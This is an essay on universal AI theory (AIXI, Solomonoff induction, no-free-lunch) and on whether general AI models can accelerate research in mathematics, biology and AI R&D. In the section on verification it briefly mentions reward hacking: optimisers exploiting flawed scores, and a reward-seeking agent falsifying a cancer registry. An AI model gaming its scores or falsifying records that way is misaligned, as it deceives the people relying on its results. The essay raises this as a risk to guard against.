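At l = 300 there are 2^300 candidates, or about 2 × 10^90. Three hundred bits is 37 characters, about half a line of print. If each candidate runs for a million steps, one action takes 2 × 10^96 operations, and a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need 2 × 10^78 seconds. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were such a supercomputer, together they could choose an action in a fiftieth of a second. Raising l to 400 bits would increase that to almost 10^21 years.

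Hutter calls AIXItl intractable, and its need for proofs is a further obstacle. A neural network that plays excellent chess does not come with a proof that it never overrates its position. AIXItl could therefore use the network only with an estimate low enough to be proven not too high, and it might then choose a weaker program with a higher estimate.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, got an approximation of AIXI to run by giving up most of its hypotheses. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers only context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and how many it uses depends on what those bits are. For example, it might use only the last bit if that bit is a one, but the last two if it is a zero. Smaller trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI. There are 458,330 trees that use at most five bits, and about 210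 billion that use at most six. An algorithm called context tree weighting can still compute the exact weighted average over all of them, because the trees share parts and each new bit changes only one short path of stored numbers.

To plan, the agent samples possible futures from its model instead of comparing them all, and it takes more samples for actions that have looked good so far. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, had recently led to great improvements in computer Go programs.

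Hutter's survey charts the agent's results on seven tasks: a cheese maze, a choice between doors with a tiger behind one of them, a four-by-four grid, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a simplified poker, and Pac-Man with a restricted view. The agent started each task without knowing the rules. The scores are average rewards per cycle over as many as a million cycles of experience, scaled so that optimal play earns 1. The agent came close to optimal play in the small tasks and improved at Pac-Man without mastering it.

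In 2012 this was a real advance, and Hutter called it a practical breakthrough. But noughts and crosses is a small game, with fewer than 6,000 legal positions. Context trees also cannot represent rules that need arithmetic or depend on events further back than the tree's depth. For example, a context tree treats the digits of π as random, although a short program can print them. Hutter hoped that a variant of the agent would learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games. In 2015 DeepMind reported a single learning method that could play 49 of them, but it used a neural network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors.

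### Why a powerful predictor cannot be short

In 2008 Legg described the practical methods derived from the theory so far as "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". He asked whether researchers had not yet found the right way to convert the theory into practical methods, or whether there was a more fundamental obstacle. He answered with a theorem about computable predictors.

Say that a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Take any computable predictor p and build a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what p predicts. The predictor gets every bit wrong. The sequence is nevertheless simple if p is simple, because a program can generate it by running p and flipping each prediction. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant. Now suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The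 flipped sequence cannot be one of them, so its complexity must be more than n, and this gives:

K(p) > n − c

Legg proved that a computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a billion bits must itself contain about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Solomonoff's predictor has a short definition and is exempt from this theorem only because it is not computable. Legg also proved that, in any given formal system, there is a level of predictive power above which nobody can prove that a predictor is that powerful, even when it is. This is a problem for methods such as AIXItl, which rely on finding proofs.

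The theorem rules out a short algorithm that can learn everything by itself. Schmidhuber points out that the most successful neural networks take about five lines of pseudocode. This is consistent with the theorem, because those lines describe only the network and how to train it, while the trained network also contains billions of numbers that came from data. A short algorithm can thus produce a powerful predictor, but the rest of the predictor's complexity has to come from data, which in practice people have to collect.

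The theorem is about the worst case. The flipped sequence is constructed to make one particular predictor fail, and nothing suggests that tumours or plasmas behave like that. A fairly short program might learn every sequence that matters to medicine, but the theory does not guarantee that one will.

### Training a network to imitate the ideal

Another approach is to train large neural networks, since training can do in advance some of the work that AIXI would do for each decision. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied this idea to Solomonoff's predictor. They fed random programs to a universal computer and trained networks to predict the output, one symbol at a time. If coin flips determine the bits, a program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each output appears with the probability that the universal prior assigns to it.

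Training penalizes a network at each symbol, more heavily the less probability the network gave that symbol. The predictor with the lowest average penalty is Solomonoff's, which averages over all the programs that might have produced the sequence, weighting each by how plausible it still is. A large enough network with perfect training would make the same predictions, and it would revise them as it read a new sequence, without changing its parameters.

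In practice, the researchers stopped each program after 1,000 steps, gave it 200 memory cells and cut its output at 256 symbols. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. Most random programs print something dull, so the researchers also used biased sampling, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that such a bias preserves universality, because it amounts to choosing a different reference machine.

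The researchers measured how much larger each network's penalty was than that of a predictor that knew the true source. In one experiment, they trained and tested networks on sources that context trees can describe, where context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, matched it. Nobody can calculate the ideal score for the outputs of random programs, so the researchers used a bound that they describe as rather loose, and every network beat it. Longer programs were harder to predict. Training on random programs also made transformers slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. When the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, the transformers failed, although context tree weighting works at any length.

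*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to language models. Text, code and mathematics come from a huge variety of processes, so a model trained to predict them approximates a weighted average over those processes. The training data take the place of the reference machine and give more weight to the kinds of pattern people care about.

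Some of their evidence comes from data compression. Good prediction gives good compression, because a symbol the predictor gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. Both networks had trained only on text.

| Compressor | Images | Speech | Images, counting the model | Speech, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048 | 14,021 |
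| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| PNG, made for images | 61.7 | 37.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 | 30.3 |

Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, compresses images better than PNG does, while the small network more than doubles their size, so Chinchilla must have learned patterns that are not specific to text. But program length also counts under the universal prior, and Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test file held only one. At the rates in the table, it would need to compress about 1.1 terabytes of images before the space it saved over FLAC made up for its own size. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found networks small enough to compete even when their size counts, but they did well only on the kinds of data they had trained on.

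### Where the analogy stops

Compression is weak evidence that a model does anything like Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any sufficiently general predictor will exploit statistical regularities, so predictive success is compatible with Solomonoff-like induction but not a sign of it. This objection is correct, and the exact matches in small experiments only partly answer it, because they concern simple sources. Other researchers have found systematic deviations from Bayesian reasoning in large language models, which Genewein and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to the gap between a finite model and the ideal.

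For the argument about fusion and cancer, it matters more how well an approximation does in an unfamiliar environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, have a precise answer. Let η (eta) be the extra penalty, in bits, that a trained predictor pays in total compared with the ideal one. Averaged over all environments by their prior weights, the extra prediction error is at most 0.69 × η. In a single environment μ, however, the total error can be of the order of:

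K(μ) + η × 2^K(μ)

The ideal predictor's error has only the first term. To see where the second comes from, suppose an environment opens with a string to which the ideal predictor gives probability 2^(−40), about one in a trillion. The trained predictor is perfect, except that after this opening it treats the next million bits as coin flips. It almost never sees the opening in training, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to its average loss. In this environment, though, it gets about half a million bits wrong. If the environment's shortest program is 40 bits long, the ideal predictor makes fewer than 40 mistakes there, however long the sequence.

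A model can therefore have nearly perfect average scores and still fail badly on a rare disease or an unusual plasma state. This is again a worst case, and the theorem does not imply that it will happen. Li and Teng also show how to reduce the risk. If a fraction λ (lambda) of the training data comes from the family of tasks that matters, the extra error there, averaged over the family, is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. At one per cent, the approximation error η is multiplied by a hundred instead of a trillion. This is a good argument for training on a lot of oncology data, but somebody must have the data or be able to generate data that resemble real tumours.

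A predictor also needs a way to choose actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces AIXI's long search through possible futures with a prediction of its own behaviour. For each available action, it predicts the result if it afterwards behaves as it expects to, and it chooses the action with the best predicted result. Its predictions of itself improve as it learns from its own choices. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing what strategy they will follow. Catt and colleagues proved that in expectation Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, provided that its own policy is among those it considers.

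Yegon Kim and Juho Lee go further in *A Model-Free Universal AI* with AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. AIQI applies universal induction directly to the total reward that follows each action, and it is the first such agent proven to be near-optimal. Both results suggest that good enough prediction could do most of what AIXI does. Neither gives a runnable program, because the predictions still come from incomputable averages.

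A chess experiment gives some support for moving the planning into the network. Genewein and colleagues describe a transformer with 270 million parameters that learned to reproduce the values that Stockfish, a leading chess program, had calculated for 530 million positions. Without any search, the transformer solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, most or all of them new to it, and reached a tournament rating of 2299. Stockfish reached 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move. The network had absorbed much of the search, but only by training on values that Stockfish had calculated by searching.

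Learning from records of other people's actions becomes a bigger problem once the model itself acts. If a chemical plant's operators opened a valve only when the pressure was safe, a model trained on their records may open the valve and take its own action as evidence that the pressure is safe. Genewein and colleagues call this causal delusion. One proposed remedy is to update the model's beliefs only on how the world responds to its actions, not on the actions themselves. Nobody had tested this proposal when the review appeared in May 2026. Training a model this way also requires a real or simulated environment in which it can act.

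### Kruel's objection

In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that we can learn almost nothing about real machines from AIXI. AIXI, he wrote, is as far from human-level intelligence in the real world as a Turing machine with an infinite tape is from a supercomputer with the capacity of a human brain. In his view, an agent can acquire abilities by induction alone only if it has unlimited computation, and an efficient learner has to rely on slow feedback from its environment. He also asked why nobody had yet seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess given only the rules.

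He was right about AIXI itself, given how much computation AIXItl needs. But his conclusion that an abstract notion of intelligence "doesn't get you anywhere" in the real world now looks weaker, because general learning does not need infinite computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules in 2017, as a later commenter on his post essentially pointed out, and language models now learn new tasks from a few examples.

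This success owes little to AIXI, however. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison is fair, because thermodynamics sets limits on all engines but does not show that a particular engine will run. Similarly, AIXI's guarantees do not carry over to trained models, so anyone who expects such a model to cure cancer has to argue from what these models can do.

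Kruel's point about slow feedback also holds. AlphaZero could play millions of games of chess against itself within hours because the rules are enough to simulate the game exactly, and the simulation runs fast.

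## Whether general learning transfers to research

The argument's third step requires that what a general learner picks up from text, code and games also helps it in research. In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the idea "complete BS" on a podcast. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough of the tree of moves in memory.

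Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in what it learns. But he argued that a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models both come close to this. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with the 747.

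Neither argument helps much with fusion or cancer. "Enough time" can be hopelessly long, as it is for Levin search. LeCun's chess example leaves out that a general learner that does a task poorly can still build a specialist for it, and in research it often would. People play chess badly, but they wrote Stockfish, which plays it superbly.

### No free lunch

Hassabis's concession refers to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. One version, about learning, assumes that every possible function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs is equally likely. Under that assumption, every learner has the same average accuracy on inputs it has not yet seen.

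An example with only four possible functions shows why. Two compounds, A and B, each either work (1) or do not (0). Two learners test A and then guess whether B works. One always guesses that B will behave like A, and the other that it will do the opposite.

| A | B | Guess "same as A" | Guess "opposite of A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
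| 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in two cases out of four, and no cleverer rule can do better. Whatever the result of testing A, two functions fit it, and they give different values for B. Likewise, with a million compounds, exactly half of all the functions that fit the tests so far give a 1 for any particular untested compound.

Wolpert and Macready's version for search has the same structure:

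Σ(f) P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ(f) P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are two methods of searching for the highest point of a function f, neither of which tries the same point twice. Each has tried m points, and d is the list of values found there. Summed over all functions, the probability of finding any given list is the same for both methods. So on average, a method that moves towards higher values does no better than one that moves towards lower ones.

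The theorem depends on treating all functions as equally likely. Suppose instead that compounds A and B are chemically similar, and that similar compounds usually behave alike. The two functions in which A and B match might then have a probability of 0.4 each, and the other two 0.1 each. The learner that guesses "same as A" is now right 80 per cent of the time, and the learner that guesses the opposite is right 20 per cent of the time.

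Equal weighting is also an odd description of the world. If an input is 20 bits long, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs and 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of them. Fewer than one in 2^48,576 of these functions has a description shorter than a million bits. The theorem's average is therefore almost entirely over functions that are close to random noise. In a world like that, the results of past experiments would give no information about the next one, so chemistry and plasma physics would not exist as subjects.

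The theorem does show that a learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that makes it prefer some hypotheses to others before it sees data, and that this bias has to suit the world the learner is in. The universal prior is one such bias. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls the theorems uninteresting in themselves, because nobody needs a machine that performs well in all environments, only in most. It then raises the better question of whether a machine that is good at many useful things might need far more resources than one that is good at a few.

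### The case for specialists

The post illustrates this with a toy model that rates an AI's social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and defines its power as the product of the three ratings. In the example, designs rated (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided design is the most powerful, even though multiplying the ratings favours balance. The result depends entirely on the effort figures, which are invented.

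Wei Dai, a computer engineer, cited human history as counter-evidence in a comment on the post. People specialised in chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any creature specialised in either, which is hard to explain if generalists who later specialise are a poor design. The post's author replied that evolution might not be a good guide and that people needed a very long time, and the work of earlier generations, to become so powerful. That is fair, but it concerns speed, and machines can copy what they have learned much faster than people can teach it.

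Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make the fullest case for LeCun's side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they cannot see their blind spots. They add that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. They see the same pattern in evolution, where a generalist organism never has the ideal traits for any one environment, and in markets, where firms that fall below the required standard disappear.

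The economy argument works only if the tasks have little in common. Suppose ten tasks each take 10 units of training, and 6 of those units go on skills that all ten share, such as reading, arithmetic and programming. Ten specialists need 100 units in total. One generalist learns the shared skills once, so it needs 6 + 10 × 4 = 46 units. If the tasks share nothing, the generalist also needs 100. How much oncology shares with programming is an empirical question that arguments about infinitely many tasks do not settle.

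Legg and Hutter's intelligence score gives each computable environment a weight, and the weights add up to a finite total. Some finite set of environments therefore carries 99 per cent of the weight, and a large enough program could do nearly as well as possible in all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, since no finite system can have strong ability in every computable environment, but a high score doesn't require that. A program with a high score might still know nothing about tumours, because they add so little to it.

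Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at any important human task and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks. A system that met this description would satisfy the third step of the argument, so they object more to the word "general" than to the hope behind it.

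An older doubt concerns how intelligence is built. In his essay "Irreducible Detail", the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether intelligence is general. Participants in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a LessWrong discussion that collected the best arguments against worrying about AI, took him to mean that minds consist of many separate modules and that AI advances through many mostly independent improvements. One of them replied that the modules in an adult brain develop through a very general learning system, so their existence is no evidence against general learning. The same commenter accepted the point about independent improvements, and later work supports it. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs. But those changes went into general models and so improved performance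 on many tasks at once, which one wouldn't expect from Hanson's view.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued in 2011 that extreme division of labour makes a modern economy work, and that specialised machines would soundly beat a general intelligence in the marketplace. That prediction looks wrong so far, since the same few general models now write code, draft letters and prove theorems. He also argued that machine learning works only where a computer can simulate the subject accurately. His example was John Koza, who spent about 20 years evolving programs by trial and error and produced about 20 useful inventions, mostly electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. This second argument is much harder to dismiss, and the recent successes of general models mostly fit it.

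### Famous problems in mathematics

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. This grows only slightly faster than n, because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

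The proof treats points of the plane as complex numbers. The number 3/5 + 4i/5 has length one, because 9/25 + 16/25 = 1, so adding it to any point moves that point by exactly one unit. A set of points has many unit distances if many pairs of its points differ by numbers of length one. In Erdős's grid, these numbers come from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems and let their degree f, a measure of how complicated they are, grow without limit. The number of points is then at most A^f and the number of unit distances is at least about B^f, with B larger than A. The exponent is therefore at least log B / log A, which stays above one however large f becomes. If A were 100 and B were 107, for example, the exponent would be about 1.015. Theorems from the 1960s about "class field towers" ensure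 that suitable number systems exist at ever higher degrees.

The model had very little help with the mathematics. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, and describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the model generated the proof in one shot, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified its result, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians then published a version that they had simplified and checked themselves. They found the model's argument unnecessarily subtle in one place, where it used many prime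 numbers and Sawin saw that one was enough.

This is good evidence that a model can carry ideas from one field to another. Number theorists knew the towers well, but their consequences for distances in the plane came as a great surprise. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Most experts probably believed the conjecture, so few people may have looked hard for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, thinks that AIs can also persist longer than mathematicians in treacherous territory without being overwhelmed. That persistence would be useful in any science. But a model with no special mathematical training has still read a huge amount of mathematics, so the result doesn't show that it would do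 as well in a subject with little written about it.

Christopher Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, implies that although a wave can focus very sharply at one moment, it cannot do so for long. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, which also settled the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews that the key to the proof is a new auxiliary equation. If so, Bubeck's remark about the May result may not apply to this proof.

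The proof was also checked differently. The next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and explains that the company afterwards asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the results. The same release contained a Lean-checked disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some computing problems are, and a mathematical construction of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists, including a Nobel laureate, helped review the construction.

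A month later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP differs from VNP, again with Lean versions. This problem, the algebraic analogue of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts on his blog.

Success on famous problems could be luck, so the success rate over many problems is more informative. On 6 October, OpenAI released a broad range of results from an internal model, alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 major open problems that OpenAI gave the model, or roughly 9 per cent. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. Only a fifth were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements. A result took about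 three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. No group of mathematicians has ever solved open problems at that rate or price, but the model failed on more than nine in ten of the problems.

### Engineering with an automatic test

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, takes the same approach outside pure mathematics. It starts with a working program and a test that scores any version of it. Language models propose changes to the code, a computer tests each new version, and the highest-scoring versions become the starting point for the next round.

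The results were useful and mostly modest. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs 49. It wrote a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and it made one component of Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

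General models of code were enough for these tasks once somebody had supplied the test, and none of the tasks needed a model made for scheduling or circuit design. Genewein and colleagues mention a larger job of this kind, in which AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In such a job the old program shows what the new one should do, so checking the work takes little human judgment. Szabo expected machine learning to work under roughly these conditions.

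### General models against specialised ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a fairly direct comparison between specialised and general systems. In 2024 DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first translated the problems into a formal language, some solutions took up to three days, and the systems scored 28 points out of 42. In 2025 a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's four and a half hours, and scored 35. The problems changed and all AI improved between the two contests, so the seven extra points don't measure the value of generality. But by 2025 a general model was clearly competitive with specialised systems in this kind of mathematics.

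The evidence from biology is less encouraging. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five "foundation models" of the cell, which had learned from the gene activity of millions of cells, and two other neural networks. The models had to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers raise the activity of two genes at once. They could learn from experiments on 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and were tested on 62 other pairs.

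None of the seven models predicted the effect of perturbing two genes together better than a formula that adds the changes caused by perturbing each gene alone. In a related test on genes that the models had not seen perturbed, training on a general atlas of cells helped only slightly, while training on other perturbation experiments helped more. Newer models may do better, and these were general only within cell biology. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a large amount of data about a subject, such as records of unaltered cells, will help predict what happens when someone intervenes in it.

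A general model could also use specialised tools, such as the additive formula or a protein predictor like AlphaFold, whenever one of them is better than its own guess. Recognising when to use a tool is harder than running it, and the model can learn this only if someone or something scores the results.

### Research tasks inside an AI company

When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, it argued that the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant areas of knowledge would also be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. This is easier to test in AI research than in any of those fields, because nearly all the work happens on computers, the agents have access to the code, and many experiments produce results within hours.

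OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could also explain the increase.

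The rates also vary greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If ability varies threefold between tasks in AI research at the same company, nobody can safely infer an agent's ability in oncology from its record in mathematics.

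Failures add up over longer projects. If a project consisted of five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of success, an agent would finish it unaided about one time in fifty. In practice, people step in. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

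The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports mixed opinions among the researchers OpenAI interviewed. They complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In a survey, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months, which suggests that even agents with uneven judgment are very valuable.

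Outside assessments reach similar conclusions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI adds that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Full automation could still come soon, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. But even with their record in mathematics, these agents still fail at more than half of such tasks in a field that suits them unusually well.

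### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to recognise and cut the DNA of viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes, so a similar system could be valuable.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot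 see them, according to the New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

If Anthropic is right that two groups found the same system independently, the pattern in the databases is more likely to be real. The discovery is weaker evidence that Claude can choose a promising question by itself if Mestre is right about the guidance. For the unit distance proof, anyone could compare a file the model generated in one shot with what mathematicians already knew. But it isn't clear from the public record how much people steered this search.

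Whoever found the enzymes first, nobody knew in early October what they did. The agents could compare millions of sequences because the sequences were already in databases. To learn what an enzyme does, someone usually has to make it, mix it with likely targets and see what happens. A predicted structure can suggest what to try, but even a very good suggestion has to be tested in the laboratory, because no program can check the answer as Lean checks a proof.

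### When candidates outrun the checks

Mathematics suits AI partly because wrong answers can be rejected quickly. When OpenAI described early scientific work with GPT-5, it warned that the model could invent plausible citations, mechanisms or proofs. A reader can look up a citation in a minute, but a laboratory can take years to reject a false mechanism for a disease. The proof checker Lean can reject a bad proof as soon as someone has translated it into formal language. AI is increasingly able to do that translation too, which is changing mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026).

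This matters more as machines produce more candidates. Suppose a laboratory test passes every drug that works and 1 per cent of those that do not. A team of experienced chemists proposes 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. The test passes those 100 and 9 duds, so 92 per cent of the drugs it passes work. Now a machine proposes a million drugs, of which 1,000 work. The test passes those 1,000 and 9,990 duds, so only 9 per cent of the drugs it passes work. The machine has found ten times as many working drugs as the chemists, but somebody has to pay for a better test to separate them from the duds.

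Picking the highest-scoring candidate does not remove the error in the scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a candidate's real quality and a measurement error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, only half of the winner's lead over the typical candidate is then real. If the test occasionally makes very large errors, a wider search can make that share even smaller, because the candidates with the largest errors fill the top of the list. An optimiser that receives the scores as feedback can also learn to produce such errors. A program that designs molecules to score well on a simplified model of drug binding will tend to find molecules that the model gets wrong, much as a reward-seeking agent may falsify a cancer registry.

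Even when Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of OpenAI's 372 results had complete Lean certificates, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Comparing the statements is much less work than checking the proofs, but doing it for hundreds of results released on one day still takes experts' time.

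The other results relied more on human readers. On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen more. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Medical researchers cannot usually correct errors within a day, and a comparable mistake about a drug target could go unnoticed until a trial failed.

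*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A test that every model passes no longer shows which one is best, and a harder test takes skilled people longer to write and grade. Developers have trouble training for an ability they cannot measure, which may be one reason agents monitor training runs so much better than they judge which research is worth doing.

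A better general learner can ease the shortage of checks by proposing fewer, better candidates. If one in ten of the machine's million drugs worked, instead of one in a thousand, 92 per cent of the drugs that passed the same laboratory test would again be ones that work. Reading everything chemists have published would probably get the machine part of the way to that success rate. Beyond that, it has to learn from test results which candidates are good, and for a new kind of drug, nobody has yet run most of those tests.

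## What must be learned by experiment

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argued that even a very clever machine would need all those tests. In *Thinkism*, posted on his blog The Technium in late 2008, he supposed that a machine smarter than any human being appears on 12 February 2045, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly was replying to a scenario in which a machine solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has the parts of a device that builds nanotechnology. He accepted that such a machine could probably exist, but denied that it could work out how the human body functions by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, or "come up with working nuclear fusion in a day" by thinking about every past nuclear experiment.

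Kelly claims that existing data are insufficient, so thinking harder about them will not produce the answer. He also claims that new data come slowly, because a cell metabolises at its own pace and physicists have to build a collider before they can use it. Either claim could be true without the other. A robot might make a missing measurement in an afternoon, and a drug designed entirely from published papers would still need years of trials.

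Kelly was also arguing against a narrower claim than it may seem. He expected AI to speed up research, hoped the speedup would be significant, and thought AI would ask questions no human would ask. A cure for cancer after twenty years of machine-led experiments would be consistent with his essay.

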